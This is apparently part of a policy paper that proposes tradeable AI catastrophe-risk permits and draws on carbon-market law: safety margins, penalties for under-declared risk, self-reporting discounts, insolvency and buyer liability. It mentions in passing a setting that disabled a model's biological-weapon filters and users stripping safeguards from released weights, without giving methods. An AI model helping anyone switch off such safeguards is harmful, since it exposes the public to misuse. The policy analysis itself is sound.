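California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, a programme for transport fuels, deals with uncertainty differently. A fuel earns credits according to its carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas it causes per unit of energy from production to use. The intensity depends partly on how the producer runs its plant, so it can turn out higher than the certified figure. A producer can add a margin of safety to that figure. The higher figure earns the fuel fewer credits, but the producer is less likely to exceed it.

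CARB (2022), in guidance last updated in July 2026, gives the example of a producer whose fuel has a measured intensity of 20. The producer adds a margin of 5, so CARB certifies the fuel at 25. Two years later, the measured intensity is 30, which is 5 above the certified value. Under a transitional rule for 2025, the producer owes no extra credits if it had meanwhile chosen a new margin of 10. If it had chosen a margin of 3, it owes credits for the whole 5, not just for the 2 that the margin failed to cover. The extra credits owed therefore jump from zero once the excess passes the margin, as they do under a band with full make-good. With either margin, CARB also cancels the credits that the fuel should never have earned.

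A self-chosen margin would still suit risk permits better than a free band would. If A thinks its model's risk is 100 but surrenders 150 permits to be safe, it can't sell the extra 50, and nobody else can use them to create risk. If the estimate is later revised to 140, A has already surrendered enough permits, so the regulator has no shortfall to forgive.

The same guidance supports treating a new estimation method separately from new evidence. CARB recently replaced the calculator that producers use to work out carbon intensity. For 2025 and 2026, a producer owes no extra credits if it runs both versions and shows that the new calculator alone caused the excess. If both versions show an excess for 2025, CARB uses the smaller excess. A permit regulator could likewise have its panel run the old and new methods on the same model, then leave any part of the rise in estimated risk that comes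 from the new method until the next compliance period.

Alternatively, the regulator could set the margin itself by requiring permits for a high percentile of the estimate. Suppose assessors think A's risk is most likely about 100 but see a 10 percent chance that it is above 400. If the regulator uses the 90th percentile, A surrenders 400 permits at the start. If later tests raise the most likely figure to 200 but rule out anything above 400, A owes nothing more. A could also reduce the number of permits it owes by doing research that narrows the range.

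Percentiles can be unstable, though, when the danger comes from an unlikely flaw. The assessor thought a model's risk was probably 50 but saw a one-in-ten chance that it was 3,550. Her 89th percentile is 50 and her 91st is 3,550, so a tiny change in her opinion could multiply the number of permits owed by 71. Her average is 400, which is also the probability of a catastrophe given what she knows. Only averages add up to the total probability that the cap is meant to limit. It therefore makes sense to base the permit count on the average and to treat any percentile charge as an additional safety margin.

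### Risk that has already passed

Surrendering permits later can make up for excess carbon emissions but not for excess risk, though the calculation so far has treated the two alike. When Nordzucker surrendered its 2,673 extra allowances, other firms could emit that much less later, so total emissions still matched the cap. Taking 300 permits out of next year's market makes next year safer, but it can't undo the extra risk that A's model created last year.

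A developer owes permits for its declared risk even if the year passes safely. There are two reasons A should also owe permits for a past risk that nobody knew about, though this is less obvious.

Society may have agreed to a total amount of risk. Suppose the regulator allows 2,000 in a million over two years and expects developers to use half in each. After A's risk is revised upward, the first year's total comes to 1,300, which leaves 700 for the second. If nothing else changed, developers would need 1,300 again, so they would have to cut their risk by nearly half. If A withdrew its model, the others would still need 900. They would have to cut their risk by 200 because of A's mistake, even though they had all declared correctly.

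If each year has a separate limit of 1,000, nothing carries over from the first year to the second. The market still has to cut 300, because A's model now needs 400 permits instead of 100, but withdrawing A's model would be more than enough.

Existing models of AI risk differ on whether a budget should count past risk. *CENTRY* sets separate allowances for the risk from a system's data, hardware and model, adds them up, and compares the sum with the system's estimated risk at every instant. If the system was over budget yesterday and is under it today, it complies today. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period, which is what a cumulative budget requires.

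Under a cumulative budget of 1,000 a year, the regulator deducts a 300 overshoot from the next year's limit, which holds the two-year total to the promised 2,000 instead of letting it reach 2,300. But this may do little good. If the regulator chose 1,000 because riskier uses of AI weren't worth the danger and safer ones were, that reasoning still applies after a lucky year, and cutting the limit to 700 would stop uses that are worth their risk. The overshoot does justify a tighter limit if it suggests that other developers' declarations are also too low, but that is a reason to re-examine their models, and the right reduction might be more or less than 300.

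The other, more convincing reason to require permits for past risk is deterrence. Suppose A must surrender permits only for risk after the revision, and the revision comes on the last day of the year. A has created a risk of 400 with only 100 permits, and it keeps the money it made by selling 200 to Developer B. The longer A's error stays hidden, the more A saves. A would therefore have an incentive to test its model slowly after deployment and to withhold worrying results from the regulator until it had to report them.

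To deter A, the regulator has to make it pay for 300 permits, but doesn't have to reduce the supply for everyone else. It can make A surrender 300 permits from next year's supply and then issue 300 new ones to the rest of the market, which keeps next year's limit at 1,000. The regulator can therefore charge A for past risk whichever kind of limit it has, and should withhold the replacement permits only if it promised the public a cumulative limit.

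### Withdrawing a model

The number of extra permits owed also depends on how long the model stays in use. Gan notes that the longer people use a deployed model, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Suppose A surrendered 100 permits for the whole year, and a panel finds at the end of June that the model's risk has been running at 400 a year since January. If A keeps the model in use, the year's risk is 400. If A withdraws it immediately, the year's risk is 200, because the model was in use for only half the year.

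| | A keeps the model in use | A withdraws it at the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the whole year | 300 extra permits | 100 extra permits |
| Charge only from the revision onwards | 150 extra permits | None, and 50 left over |

In the bottom row, A had already surrendered 50 permits for the second half of the year. Under either rule, withdrawing the model saves A the 200 permits it would otherwise have needed for July to December. This gives A a reason to withdraw a dangerous model as soon as the evidence arrives, even if A also owes extra permits for the time before the withdrawal.

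A developer can end the obligation by withdrawing a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, as long as nobody has stolen a copy and the model hasn't already started something harmful that will continue without it. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and run it. The developer can't withdraw those copies, so the risk continues for as long as people use them.

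Suppose A had released its model's weights, and use of the model halves every year as better ones appear. At the declared risk, the permits for all years would add up to $100 + 50 + 25 + \dots = 200$. At the revised risk, they add up to 800. The shortfall is 600 permits, twice the first year's shortfall, and nothing A does to the model can reduce it. It might grow if users remove the model's safeguards.

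Carmakers can face a similar problem. CBS News' *GM fined nearly $146 million for excess emissions from 5.9 million vehicles* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that certain General Motors pickups and SUVs from model years 2012 to 2018 emitted on average over 10 percent more carbon dioxide than the company had first claimed. Under the settlement announced in EPA's *General Motors Agrees to Retire 50 million Metric Tons of Greenhouse Gas*, the company gave up emissions credits worth about 8.5 tonnes for each vehicle. It also paid a penalty of almost 146 million dollars. US rules calculate these credits over a vehicle's expected lifetime, so a carmaker can surrender credits at once to cover years of future driving.

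The regulator could charge for released weights in the same way, but it would be much less sure of the total, because a copied file never wears out, whereas a car lasts for a fairly predictable distance. A yearly bill would avoid having to guess how long people will use the model, but it would come too late to influence A. Expensive permits can lead a developer to withdraw a hosted model, but with released weights they can only influence the decision to release. A developer should therefore surrender permits for the model's expected lifetime before it publishes the weights. A high-percentile charge is easiest to justify in this case.

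### When the estimate falls

Section 95858 deals only with under-reporting, but California's fuel programme also corrects over-reporting. If a fuel turns out cleaner than its certified figure, CARB issues credits for the difference, starting with fuel sold in 2025. But a producer whose fuel is dirtier than certified owes four times the difference, according to CARB's *2025 LCFS Amendment Implementation FAQ* (2025).

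Without refunds, developers would surrender too many permits even if every declaration were honest. In the earlier example of a safety test, A's estimate had about a one-in-ten chance of rising by 300 and otherwise fell by about 33, so on average it didn't change. If the regulator demands permits after a rise but refunds none after a fall, A can expect to surrender 30 extra permits. Its permits would then cover a risk of 130 in a million on average, when its average risk is 100. A regulator might welcome this as a correction for developers' tendency to deploy models that scored low on risk by luck, but developers that had already corrected for luck would owe just as many extra permits.

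Refunds also affect what developers declare in the first place. Suppose a developer later surrenders $m$ permits for each one it is short and gets back a fraction $f$ of each one it surrendered needlessly. Ignoring interest and price changes, it minimises its expected cost by declaring a figure that the revised risk will exceed with probability

$$P = \frac{1-f}{m-f}$$

If the developer surrenders one permit for each missing permit and gets no refunds ($m = 1$, $f = 0$), $P$ is 1. It declares the lowest figure it can defend, since a missing permit costs no more later than it does now. If it must surrender four permits for each missing one, $P$ falls to one in four. If it also gets back 90 percent of its spare permits, $P$ falls to about 3 percent, because overstating the risk loses it only a tenth of those spares. With a full refund, $P$ is zero, and the developer might as well declare the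 highest plausible figure and wait for the refund.

That would suit a regulator worried about catastrophe, but a multiplier of four would be unworkable for errors as large as A's. With a shortfall of 300, A would owe 1,200 permits, more than the whole market's annual supply. A smaller multiplier could have much of the same effect if combined with a generous refund. With a multiplier of 1.5 and a refund of 90 percent, $P$ is about 17 percent, and A would owe 450 permits.

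The main danger of refunds is that a developer could commission test after test and submit only the one that made its model look safest. To prevent this, the regulator should give refunds only when the panel that handles upward revisions lowers the model's risk estimate, using all the tests the developer registered. If the regulator collects extra permits for past risk, it should also refund any excess permits surrendered in the past, by adding permits to the following year's supply. If it collects extra permits only for future risk, a lower estimate should only reduce the number the developer surrenders from then on. A regulator that collected extra permits for past risk but applied lower estimates only to future risk would again collect too many permits.

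## Charging the developer

Developer A is the obvious party to supply its 300 missing permits, because it declared the risk and knew more about its model than anyone else. It ran the tests, chose to deploy based on the results and can see how customers use the product, while Developer B saw only a number. A developer is also usually in the best position to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. For example, no buyer of permits could have found the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapon filters.

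A can also reduce the risk by withdrawing its model or adding safeguards. If the regulator charged B instead, B could only cut back its own model, which was never riskier than declared.

A made money from the error too. Suppose permits trade at 1 million dollars each. If A had correctly declared 400, it would have kept its 300 permits and bought another 100. Instead it sold 200, which left it 300 million dollars better off. Making A surrender 300 permits takes this gain away if the price hasn't changed.

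Developer liability is also simple to administer. The regulator doesn't have to trace who bought A's permits, and buyers can trust a permit without investigating its seller. The case for charging A is weaker when the model's risk rises because the world has become more dangerous since an accurate declaration, as A misled nobody. But the increase counts only from the date of the change, and A is still the firm that can respond to it.

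Carbon markets already require a firm to make up the difference when its own reporting errors leave it short of allowances. European courts have had to decide when to punish the firm as well.

### A sugar refinery's honest mistake

The sugar company Nordzucker had a decent excuse for leaving 2,673 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of its report for 2005. In June 2004, the German environment ministry had told the sugar industry's association that emissions trading did not cover drying facilities. It did cover boilers above a certain size that made steam for refining. Nordzucker's steam generator served both purposes, and the company left out the emissions from drying beet pulp. An independent verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered 40,288 allowances by the deadline of April 30, 2006.

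The German Emissions Trading Authority itself then checked the report and asked for a correction. Nordzucker surrendered the other 2,673 allowances on April 24, 2007, six days before the next annual deadline. In December, the authority nevertheless demanded the EU's excess emissions penalty of 40 euros per tonne, or 106,920 euros in total. The penalty applies automatically to firms that surrender too few allowances on time, and the rate rose to 100 euros after the market's first three years. Two German courts sided with Nordzucker, and the country's highest administrative court asked for a ruling on EU law.

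In April 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the automatic penalty did not apply. EU law required firms to surrender allowances for their verified emissions, and Nordzucker had done so by the deadline. The court would not automatically penalize a firm for breaching a duty that the law did not clearly specify. It also thought the penalty would be disproportionate, because a firm acting in good faith can't predict what a later check will find. Member states could still punish firms for bad reports under their own laws, but they had to consider whether the firm had acted honestly or fraudulently.

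The Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in this case pointed out that the EU's emissions trading directive contained no express duty to surrender more allowances after the deadline, but left countries free to impose one. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Emissionshandel; Sanktionszahlung bei nach dem Abgabezeitpunkt festgestelltem Berichtsfehler* (2015), the final German judgment, found that duty in German law, which gave a firm until the next April 30 to supply what was missing. A risk-permit law should therefore state explicitly that developers must surrender any missing permits later. If it only required developers to surrender permits for their verified risk, A could argue that it owed nothing more once an assessor had approved its figure of 100.

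The German judges also explained why they would not punish a careful firm for a reporting error. The rules for calculating emissions were complicated, and even such a firm could make copying or arithmetic mistakes. A stiff penalty would add little accuracy, because an independent verifier had already checked everything. Manipulation was extremely unlikely, judging by the cases before the court.

This reasoning is much less reassuring for AI, where estimates are easier to skew and an outside reviewer may see only what the developer chooses to show. A should get Nordzucker's lenient treatment only if it gave an independent assessor every relevant test result, including the unfavorable ones.

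### Late surrender is different

The same court was far stricter with two Swedish companies in the Billerud group, which had emitted 10,828 and 42,433 tonnes in 2006. Both had enough allowances in their accounts at the deadline but hadn't surrendered them, which they blamed on an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden fined them 433,120 and 1,697,320 euros, and they argued that they had done no environmental harm.

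The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013). The penalty was for failing to surrender allowances, whether or not the firm had them. National courts could not reduce it, and the only excuse was *force majeure*, meaning unforeseeable outside events that make compliance impossible despite all due care. The Court also noted that firms received some of the new year's allowances two months before the deadline, so a full account in April didn't prove that a firm had enough for the year before.

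In April 2016, the air transport company Luxaviation bought 6,428 allowances and received an automatic message that the transaction was complete. It thought it had surrendered them, but the message only confirmed the purchase. Luxembourg fined it 642,800 euros for failing to surrender them, which the company said threatened its survival. In *Luxaviation SA v Ministre de l'Environnement* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that a court could not reduce the fine, and that an employee's mistake or a computer fault was not enough by itself to count as *force majeure*.

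Nordzucker's reporting error left 2,673 tonnes uncovered, yet it paid no penalty, while the Billerud companies owned an allowance for every tonne but surrendered them late and paid over 2 million euros. Lateness is treated more strictly because, as the Bundesverwaltungsgericht explained, deadlines are easy to meet and a careful firm can always avoid a penalty for missing one. Without that penalty, a firm might also delay surrendering allowances to speculate on the price. Reporting errors are harder to avoid, so it makes sense to look at how they happened before punishing anyone.

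The EU still treats misreporting and late surrender separately. A firm that surrenders allowances late pays a penalty of 100 euros per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still surrender the missing allowances. The annual deadline is now September 30. Germany has been able to fine firms for deliberate or careless misreporting since its 2011 law. Its current law, in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), has separate sections for enforcing the duty to report and the duty to surrender.

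California's carbon market also treats under-reporting differently from missing a surrender date. Under section 95858, a firm that under-reported supplies at most the missing permits. The penalty for missing a surrender date was four permits for each one missing, at least under the rules in force before the 2026 overhaul.

For risk permits, A should likewise owe the 300 permits regardless of fault, and any punishment should depend on what it knew and did. If A misses the deadline after the regulator has told it the number and the date, the penalty should be automatic. But this is fair only if A can get the permits. Its 300 permits are nearly a third of the annual supply, whereas a refinery that needs 2,673 allowances can buy them in a market of billions.

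### When it pays to understate

Requiring only the missing permits is not much of a deterrent. Suppose a developer knows its true risk and leaves one permit's worth out of its declaration. It saves the current price, $p_0$. With probability $d$, somebody discovers the understatement, and the developer must then surrender $m$ permits at the later price, $p_1$, discounted to today's money. The expected cost is $d \times m \times p_1$, so understating pays unless

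$$d \times m \times \frac{p_1}{p_0} \geq 1$$

The table shows the smallest multiplier $m$ that removes the profit. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent and the price doesn't change, $m$ has to be at least four. This is the earlier formula for $P$ without refunds, where a multiplier of four gave a $P$ of one in four.

| Chance of discovery | Price halves | Price stays the same | Price doubles |
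|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 (full make-good is enough) |

Nordzucker's case shows how much the price of allowances can matter. EU allowances cost more than ten euros each in April 2006 but about a euro or less a year later, because governments had issued too many and firms couldn't save them for the next trading period. Nordzucker had made an honest mistake, and correcting it late meant it covered those 2,673 tonnes for perhaps a tenth of what they would have cost on time. A firm that had left them out deliberately would have profited even if it was certain to be caught.

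The regulator can't rely on the price of risk permits to deter anyone, because the price might rise or fall. If the flaw in A's model turns up in other developers' models, they will need more permits too, which would push the price up. But they might also withdraw their models, which would free permits and push the price down.

A fixed penalty has a related weakness, because it deters least when allowances are expensive and cheating saves the most. In the Billerud case, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the 40-euro penalty was double the allowance price that futures markets had expected. At that price, a late firm lost the value of three allowances per tonne, counting the one it still had to surrender. This would deter a firm that had at least a one-in-three chance of getting caught. If allowances cost 100 euros, a 100-euro penalty brings the total to only two allowances'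 worth, and the chance of getting caught must be at least one in two to deter the firm. For risk permits, the regulator should set the penalty as a multiple of the current price.

A multiplier of four is unworkable if A has to cover it entirely in permits. The regulator could instead take 300 permits and charge A 900 million dollars for the other 900, at the current price. This would restore the cap without removing all the permits from the market. A better option is to make discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery is 80 percent, a multiplier of 1.25 is enough, and A would owe the equivalent of 375 permits instead of 1,200.

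### The cost of finding out

The main objection to charging developers is that they may prefer not to look for evidence of higher risk if finding it means surrendering more permits. Carbon emitters have less of this problem because meters record their emissions automatically, while a developer has to decide to run a test.

In the earlier example of a safety test without refunds, A loses 30 permits on average if it runs the test. If A does nothing, there is perhaps a 25 percent chance that outsiders will run the same test, so A loses only 7.5 permits on average. By not testing, A saves an average of 22.5 permits, worth 22.5 million dollars, plus the cost of the test.

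Full refunds would remove this saving, because the test doesn't change A's estimate on average. A would then have no financial reason to avoid the test, but the refunds wouldn't reward A for running it. Finding a problem early has some benefit, since A can withdraw the model before it uses up more permits. But withdrawing it also means losing its revenue, which may be worth far more than the permits.

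Suppose A runs the test anyway and gets the bad result. It now has to choose between reporting it and hiding it. If a developer that reports its own error must surrender $s$ permits for each missing one, reporting is at least as cheap as hiding when

$$s \leq d \times m \times \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If the multiplier is the same for everyone, reporting always costs more than hiding at constant prices, because a developer that reports pays for certain instead of only if it is caught. A higher multiplier doesn't help, since it raises both costs in the same proportion. Self-reporting therefore has to come with a discount. If A owes one permit per missing permit when it reports and four when it is caught hiding, it breaks even at a 25 percent chance of discovery and should report if the chance is higher.

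The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that if a firm that reports its own violation pays slightly less than it would expect to pay by hiding it, the regulator saves the cost of an investigation without weakening deterrence. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy. It can waive the punitive part of a penalty when a firm finds a violation through voluntary checks, discloses it promptly and fixes it, but it can still collect what the firm saved by breaking the rules.

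California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard is harsher on honest errors. Its fourfold charge on fuel that is dirtier than certified applies whether or not the producer hid anything, with exceptions for new calculators and safety margins. Verifiers regularly check producers' operating data, so discovery is likely, and the formula requires a multiplier much lower than four. The charge does encourage producers to certify a cautious figure. For risk permits, though, a multiplier that large should apply only to concealment, because otherwise A would owe 1,200 permits for reporting the result of its own test.

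| How the shortfall came to light | What A should owe |
|---|---|
| A found it and reported it promptly | 300 permits |
| Outsiders found something A had no reason to know | 300 permits |
| A skipped or botched a test the rules required | 300 permits and a fine for carelessness |
| A had the result and hid it | 300 permits and the price of 900 more |

The fine for skipped tests matters because a developer with no result to report can't benefit from the self-reporting discount. In the table, A pays the same whether it or an outsider discovers the extra risk, so it still gains if nobody looks. The regulator therefore has to make some tests compulsory throughout a model's deployment. A public register of tests would also show if A had started a test in March and never filed the result, which would be much easier to prove than what A's managers privately suspected.

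Outside testing makes discovery more likely without relying on A's honesty. But people who test a hosted model normally need an account, and the developer can close it or threaten to sue. Even invited reviewers may not be free to publish. Anthropic, for example, could veto publication of METR's August review. A permit law should guarantee qualified testers access and let them send their findings straight to the expert panel. It should also protect both testers and employees from retaliation, because employees are the most likely to know about a discarded result.

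The regulator could also pay for good information. A reward of five percent of a 900-million-dollar concealment charge would be 45 million dollars, which should be enough to interest most employees. But rewards also encourage false alarms, and the brief shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed how disruptive an unconfirmed finding can be. The regulator should therefore pay only after the panel confirms the result, and testers should keep dangerous details confidential until then.

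### A developer that cannot pay

This assumes that A can pay. Suppose it has 100 million dollars in cash and expects to earn another 400 million from its model over the rest of the year. At 1 million dollars each, it could afford 300 permits. Then the panel announces that the model is four times as risky as declared. A withdraws it and loses 300 million of the expected revenue. Other developers discover the same flaw, and the price of a permit doubles. A now has 200 million dollars in cash and expected revenue, but the 300 permits would cost 600 million.

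Charging the developer carries what bankers call wrong-way risk, because the firm owes more for the same reason that it is less able to pay. AI developers are especially exposed to this risk, since the model that creates the debt may also be their main source of income. The suspension of Fable 5 cut off all of that model's customers at once. A developer that depends on new investment may also lose investors when the bad news comes out. A company like Google, which earns most of its money elsewhere, could absorb the loss more easily.

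A's 200 million dollars will buy only 100 permits at the new price. A's limited funds also remove its incentive to declare honestly. However large the multiplier is, A can't lose more than it has, so it surrenders at most a third of a permit for each one it is missing. Even if discovery is certain and the price doubles, the left side of the understatement formula is $1 \times 1/3 \times 2$, or about 0.67, so understating is still profitable. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof.

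Bankrupt firms have been a problem in carbon markets too. Ziegelwerk Höxter, a German brickworks, stopped operating in September 2011, and a court opened insolvency proceedings in November. The authorities told its insolvency administrator, Sandra Bitter, to report the company's emissions and surrender allowances for the year. She replied that the company had shut down before the proceedings began, so the state should register a claim like any other creditor. The authorities estimated that 3,323 tonnes of emissions were not covered by allowances and imposed a penalty of 332,300 euros.

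The Berlin court that heard her challenge asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether 100 euros per tonne was excessive, partly because allowances had become so much cheaper. In *Bitter v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2015), the Court of Justice held that it was not. It did not decide whether an insolvency administrator has to surrender a closed company's allowances at all, because the Berlin court had not raised that question.

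The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025) considered whether an insolvency administrator must surrender allowances for emissions from before the insolvency. The airline in the case stopped flying in January 2013 and entered insolvency that April. The authorities wanted 27,421 allowances for its 2012 emissions and a penalty of 2,716,900 euros. The judges found that German law at the time placed no such duty on the administrator, and asked the EU court whether EU law did. They also doubted that it was fair to penalise an administrator for missing a deadline when it was unclear whether the deadline applied to him.

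Germany's 2025 law provides that all of a firm's emissions trading duties continue during insolvency. But the firm may not have the money to meet them, so the regulator's rank among its creditors matters. If the regulator ranks with A's ordinary creditors and they get 20 cents on the dollar, its claim for 300 permits, valued at the original price, brings in 60 million dollars, which buys 30 permits after the price has doubled. If the regulator ranks ahead of them, it could recover much more, but at their expense. The German judges thought that only the legislature could decide this, because the constitution protects creditors' claims as property. A permit law should give the regulator priority from the start. Lenders could then take that into account, and would have a reason to check whether a developer's declared risk was believable before lending.

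Another possibility is successor liability, which makes whoever takes over a business responsible for its debts. Under the German law that applied to the airline, a new operator inherited the old one's unmet duties. Successor liability doesn't help when a business closes and nobody takes it over.

An AI developer could also avoid the charge fairly easily. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying the company. In a similar deal, the buyer could take everything valuable and leave the developer with the permit debt. The debt should therefore pass to anyone who acquires the right to run the model, and the regulator should be able to block a deal that would leave the developer unable to pay. A parent company should also guarantee its subsidiary's declarations, so that it can't deploy a risky model through a firm with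 no assets.

The safest approach is to collect financial security before deployment, as regulators do when they require mining companies to post bonds for site cleanup. An insurer or bank could promise to pay if the developer can't, and its fee would reflect how much it trusted the developer's risk estimate. But a flaw shared by several models could bankrupt the insurer or bank too, so it would need enough capital to cover several developers at once.

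A cash deposit, like A's own cash, buys fewer permits if the price rises. If A deposits 300 million dollars, enough for 300 permits, and the price then doubles, the money buys only 150. Depositing 300 permits instead would avoid this problem, but nobody can use permits while they are on deposit. If every developer had to deposit three permits for each one it surrendered, a supply of 1,000 would cover only 250 in a million of declared risk. The other 750 permits would be held in case of errors that most developers never make.

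A smaller deposit could apply only to permits that a developer wants to sell. Suppose the developer had to hold back one in four of its spare permits until the regulator could no longer reopen its declaration. A would deposit 50 of its 200 spare permits and sell 150. It would have 50 million dollars less in cash, so after the bad news it could buy 75 permits instead of 100. The regulator would receive 125 permits, including the deposit. That is 25 more than without a deposit, but the other 175 would still have to come from somebody else.

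## Charging the buyers: how California cancels offset credits after sale

Developer B, which used the 200 permits A sold, could supply at least some of the permits that A can't afford. B did nothing wrong, but California holds buyers of offset credits liable even when they aren't at fault. If the state cancels a credit that a refinery bought in good faith and surrendered years ago, the refinery has to replace it.

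### From suspicion to replacement

The California Air Resources Board (CARB)'s *Final Regulation Order* sets out section 95985 of the state's carbon market regulation, with its 2026 changes. Under that section, CARB can cancel an offset credit for any of three reasons.

The first is that the project's report overstated its emissions reduction by more than five percent. If $I$ is the number of credits CARB issued and $R$ is the reduction it now believes took place, then

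$$\text{credits cancelled} = I - R \quad \text{if } I > 1.05R$$

and zero otherwise. CARB doesn't take off the five percent, as it does when a firm under-reports its own emissions. Suppose a project really avoided 10,000 tonnes. If CARB issued 10,500 credits, they all stay valid, but if it issued 10,501, it cancels 501. A refinery that reported 10,000 tonnes and emitted 10,501 would owe one extra permit.

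CARB can also cancel credits if the project broke an environmental or health and safety law while earning them. For four of the six project types, it cancels only the credits earned while the project was breaking the law, and for the other two it cancels all the credits for that reporting period. The third reason is double issuance, where another programme has issued credits for the same project and period, so two buyers could claim the same tonne.

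CARB can't use a later update to its method, or a later forest fire, as a reason to cancel old credits. A separate rule covers lost forests, partly through a shared pool of credits called the Forest Buffer Account.

When CARB makes an initial finding against a project, it immediately blocks transfers of every credit from the report in question. It then notifies the project's operator and the companies that hold or have used the credits. They have 25 days to respond, and CARB has 30 days to decide once it has all the information. Because CARB can keep asking for information, the block can last much longer than 55 days.

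If CARB cancels the credits, it removes the unused ones from their owners' accounts. Companies that have already used theirs get six months to replace them with valid credits or allowances, and each one they fail to replace is a violation. If only some of the credits from a report were bad, CARB spreads the loss in proportion:

$$\text{credits to replace} = \text{credits used} \times \frac{I - R}{I}$$

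Suppose CARB issued 10,000 credits and only 8,000 were sound. A refinery that used 3,000 must replace 600, and a trader still holding 1,000 loses 200. Nobody has to identify which 2,000 credits were bad, which would be impossible because they all came from the same report.

If a company that used the credits has gone out of business, the project operator must replace them. Successor liability has also applied to project operators and forest owners since 2019, according to Justia's copy of the earlier regulation.

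The Washington State Department of Ecology's rules for offset credits are very similar, with the same five percent threshold and block on transfers. But for credits under California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, CARB looks first to the firm that generated them or whoever else was responsible for the error, rather than the buyer, as Justia's *California Code of Regulations* shows.

A practical reason to treat offsets differently is that CARB already regulates the refinery that uses a credit, while the project may be a dairy farm in Wisconsin with no other dealings with California. This reason doesn't apply to risk permits. Developer A needs permits for its own model, so the regulator can enforce its rules against A as easily as against B.

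### How long a buyer stays exposed

Before 2026, CARB could cancel a credit for up to eight years after the end of the period in which the project earned it. The operator could shorten this to three years by getting a favourable check from a different verification firm. For some projects, the new firm rechecks the original report. For others, it checks a later report, which shortens the window for up to three earlier periods.

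The California Air Resources Board's *Staff Report* (2026) points out a flaw in the old starting date. Forest projects can delay verification for up to six years, so most of the eight-year window could pass before CARB issued any credits. A three-year window could in principle have closed before anyone could buy them. The window now starts when CARB issues the credits.

The old rule required a different firm for the second check but not different people, so a verifier could change employers and approve the same project again. Now the second team can't include anyone from the first, and the window shortens only after CARB approves the second check.

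CARB's board adopted these changes in May, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026), but they may not last. The Los Angeles Times' *Environmental justice group sues California over carbon market overhaul* (2026) reports on a lawsuit seeking to make CARB withdraw its approval of the whole package, although the complaint is mainly about new allowances for manufacturers.

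### One day of mishandled brine

CARB's first investigation was by far its largest. Clean Harbors ran an incinerator in El Dorado, Arkansas, that destroyed old refrigerants and foam-blowing agents, which warm the climate much more than carbon dioxide does. Projects earned California credits by having these gases burned there. In May 2014, after Clean Harbors settled with EPA over a breach of federal waste law, CARB began reviewing all the credits from the plant.

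CARB froze about 4.3 million credits. Carbon Pulse's *California clears livestock methane project in latest offset probe* recalls that this was over half of the credits it had issued by then. The lawyers O'Brien and Kempf (2014) explain that EPA inspectors had found that Clean Harbors' plant wasn't treating calcium chloride brine, a salty by-product, as hazardous waste. This breach was unrelated to refrigerants. CARB counted it from February 2, 2012, when Clean Harbors received the inspectors' report, until the next day, when the company changed how it handled the brine.

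In October 2014, CARB proposed to cancel 231,154 credits. The Western States Petroleum Association, which represents oil companies, objected to what it called an "Unauthorized Confiscation of Offsets". Evolution Markets' *ARB Makes Final Call on Offset Invalidations* (2014) reports that CARB reduced the number to 88,955 on November 14. According to Ecosystem Marketplace's *Despite Market Outcry, California Voids Some Carbon Offsets* (2014), CARB spared a second project because that project hadn't earned its credits during the breach.

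For about five and a half months, CARB had therefore frozen nearly fifty credits for each one it cancelled. Offset prices hardly moved, but Evolution Markets saw trading fall considerably. Clean Harbors told the commodity news service ICIS (2014) that it would leave the market whatever CARB decided. Its existing projects could still earn credits, and CaliforniaCarbon.info's *Offset Scorecard* (2014) counted 1,067,290 new ones in one day after the case closed.

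The 88,955 credits came from a project by EOS Climate, which didn't run the incinerator. Anyone who had used them had to replace them because of a mistake by their supplier's contractor. A careful buyer might have asked for the plant's inspection records, but it would also have had to guess that a dispute about brine could void credits for burning refrigerants.

The California Air Resources Board's *Offset Credit Invalidation* page lists five later investigations, all at farms that earned credits by destroying methane from livestock. CARB investigated Bos Dairy in Indiana over its air permits and decided in 2016 not to cancel any credits. In January 2020, it cancelled 18,867 credits from Scenic View Dairy in Michigan because the dairy had broken state environmental rules, even though CARB accepted in its *Final Determination* that the emissions reductions were real. Between 2020 and 2022,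 it investigated two Wisconsin farms, Central Sands Dairy twice and Dairyland Farm once. Quebec's environment ministry (2020) published a notice about the first Central Sands investigation because companies in Quebec's linked carbon market can also use California's credits.

All these cases were about whether a project had obeyed some other law, not whether it had exaggerated its reductions, which is the closest equivalent to a developer declaring too little risk. California's experience therefore shows how a regulator can cancel credits after a sale and how that affects trading, but not whether buyers are good at spotting false claims.

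The Environmental Defense Fund's *California's experience with buyer liability* is more optimistic and suggests that buyers' care helped keep cancellations low. It reports that CARB had cancelled only 107,822 credits, or 0.3 percent of the 35 million for which buyers were liable. The 35 million looks too low, because buyers have also been liable for new forest credits since July 2014. The cancelled credits were 0.06 percent of all 173 million issued. Buyer liability doesn't seem to have deterred companies from using offsets, which covered about 4.5 percent of what they owed in 2013 and 2014 and 6.4 percent in the next three years.

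But a low cancellation rate can also mean that CARB rarely checks for errors, or that the worst errors aren't grounds for cancellation. Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2021 that California had issued about 30 million too many forest credits, because its official method compared forests with unsuitable regional averages. CARB disputed this. Even if the estimate is right, nobody has to replace credits from projects that applied the method correctly.

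### What buyers paid to avoid the risk

California used to make an exception for forests. If CARB cancelled a forest credit issued before July 2014, the forest owner had to replace it, even if a refinery had already used it. For forest credits issued since then, the refinery has to replace them, as it does credits from other projects. The market therefore had two kinds of credit that each covered one tonne and differed only in who bore the risk of cancellation.

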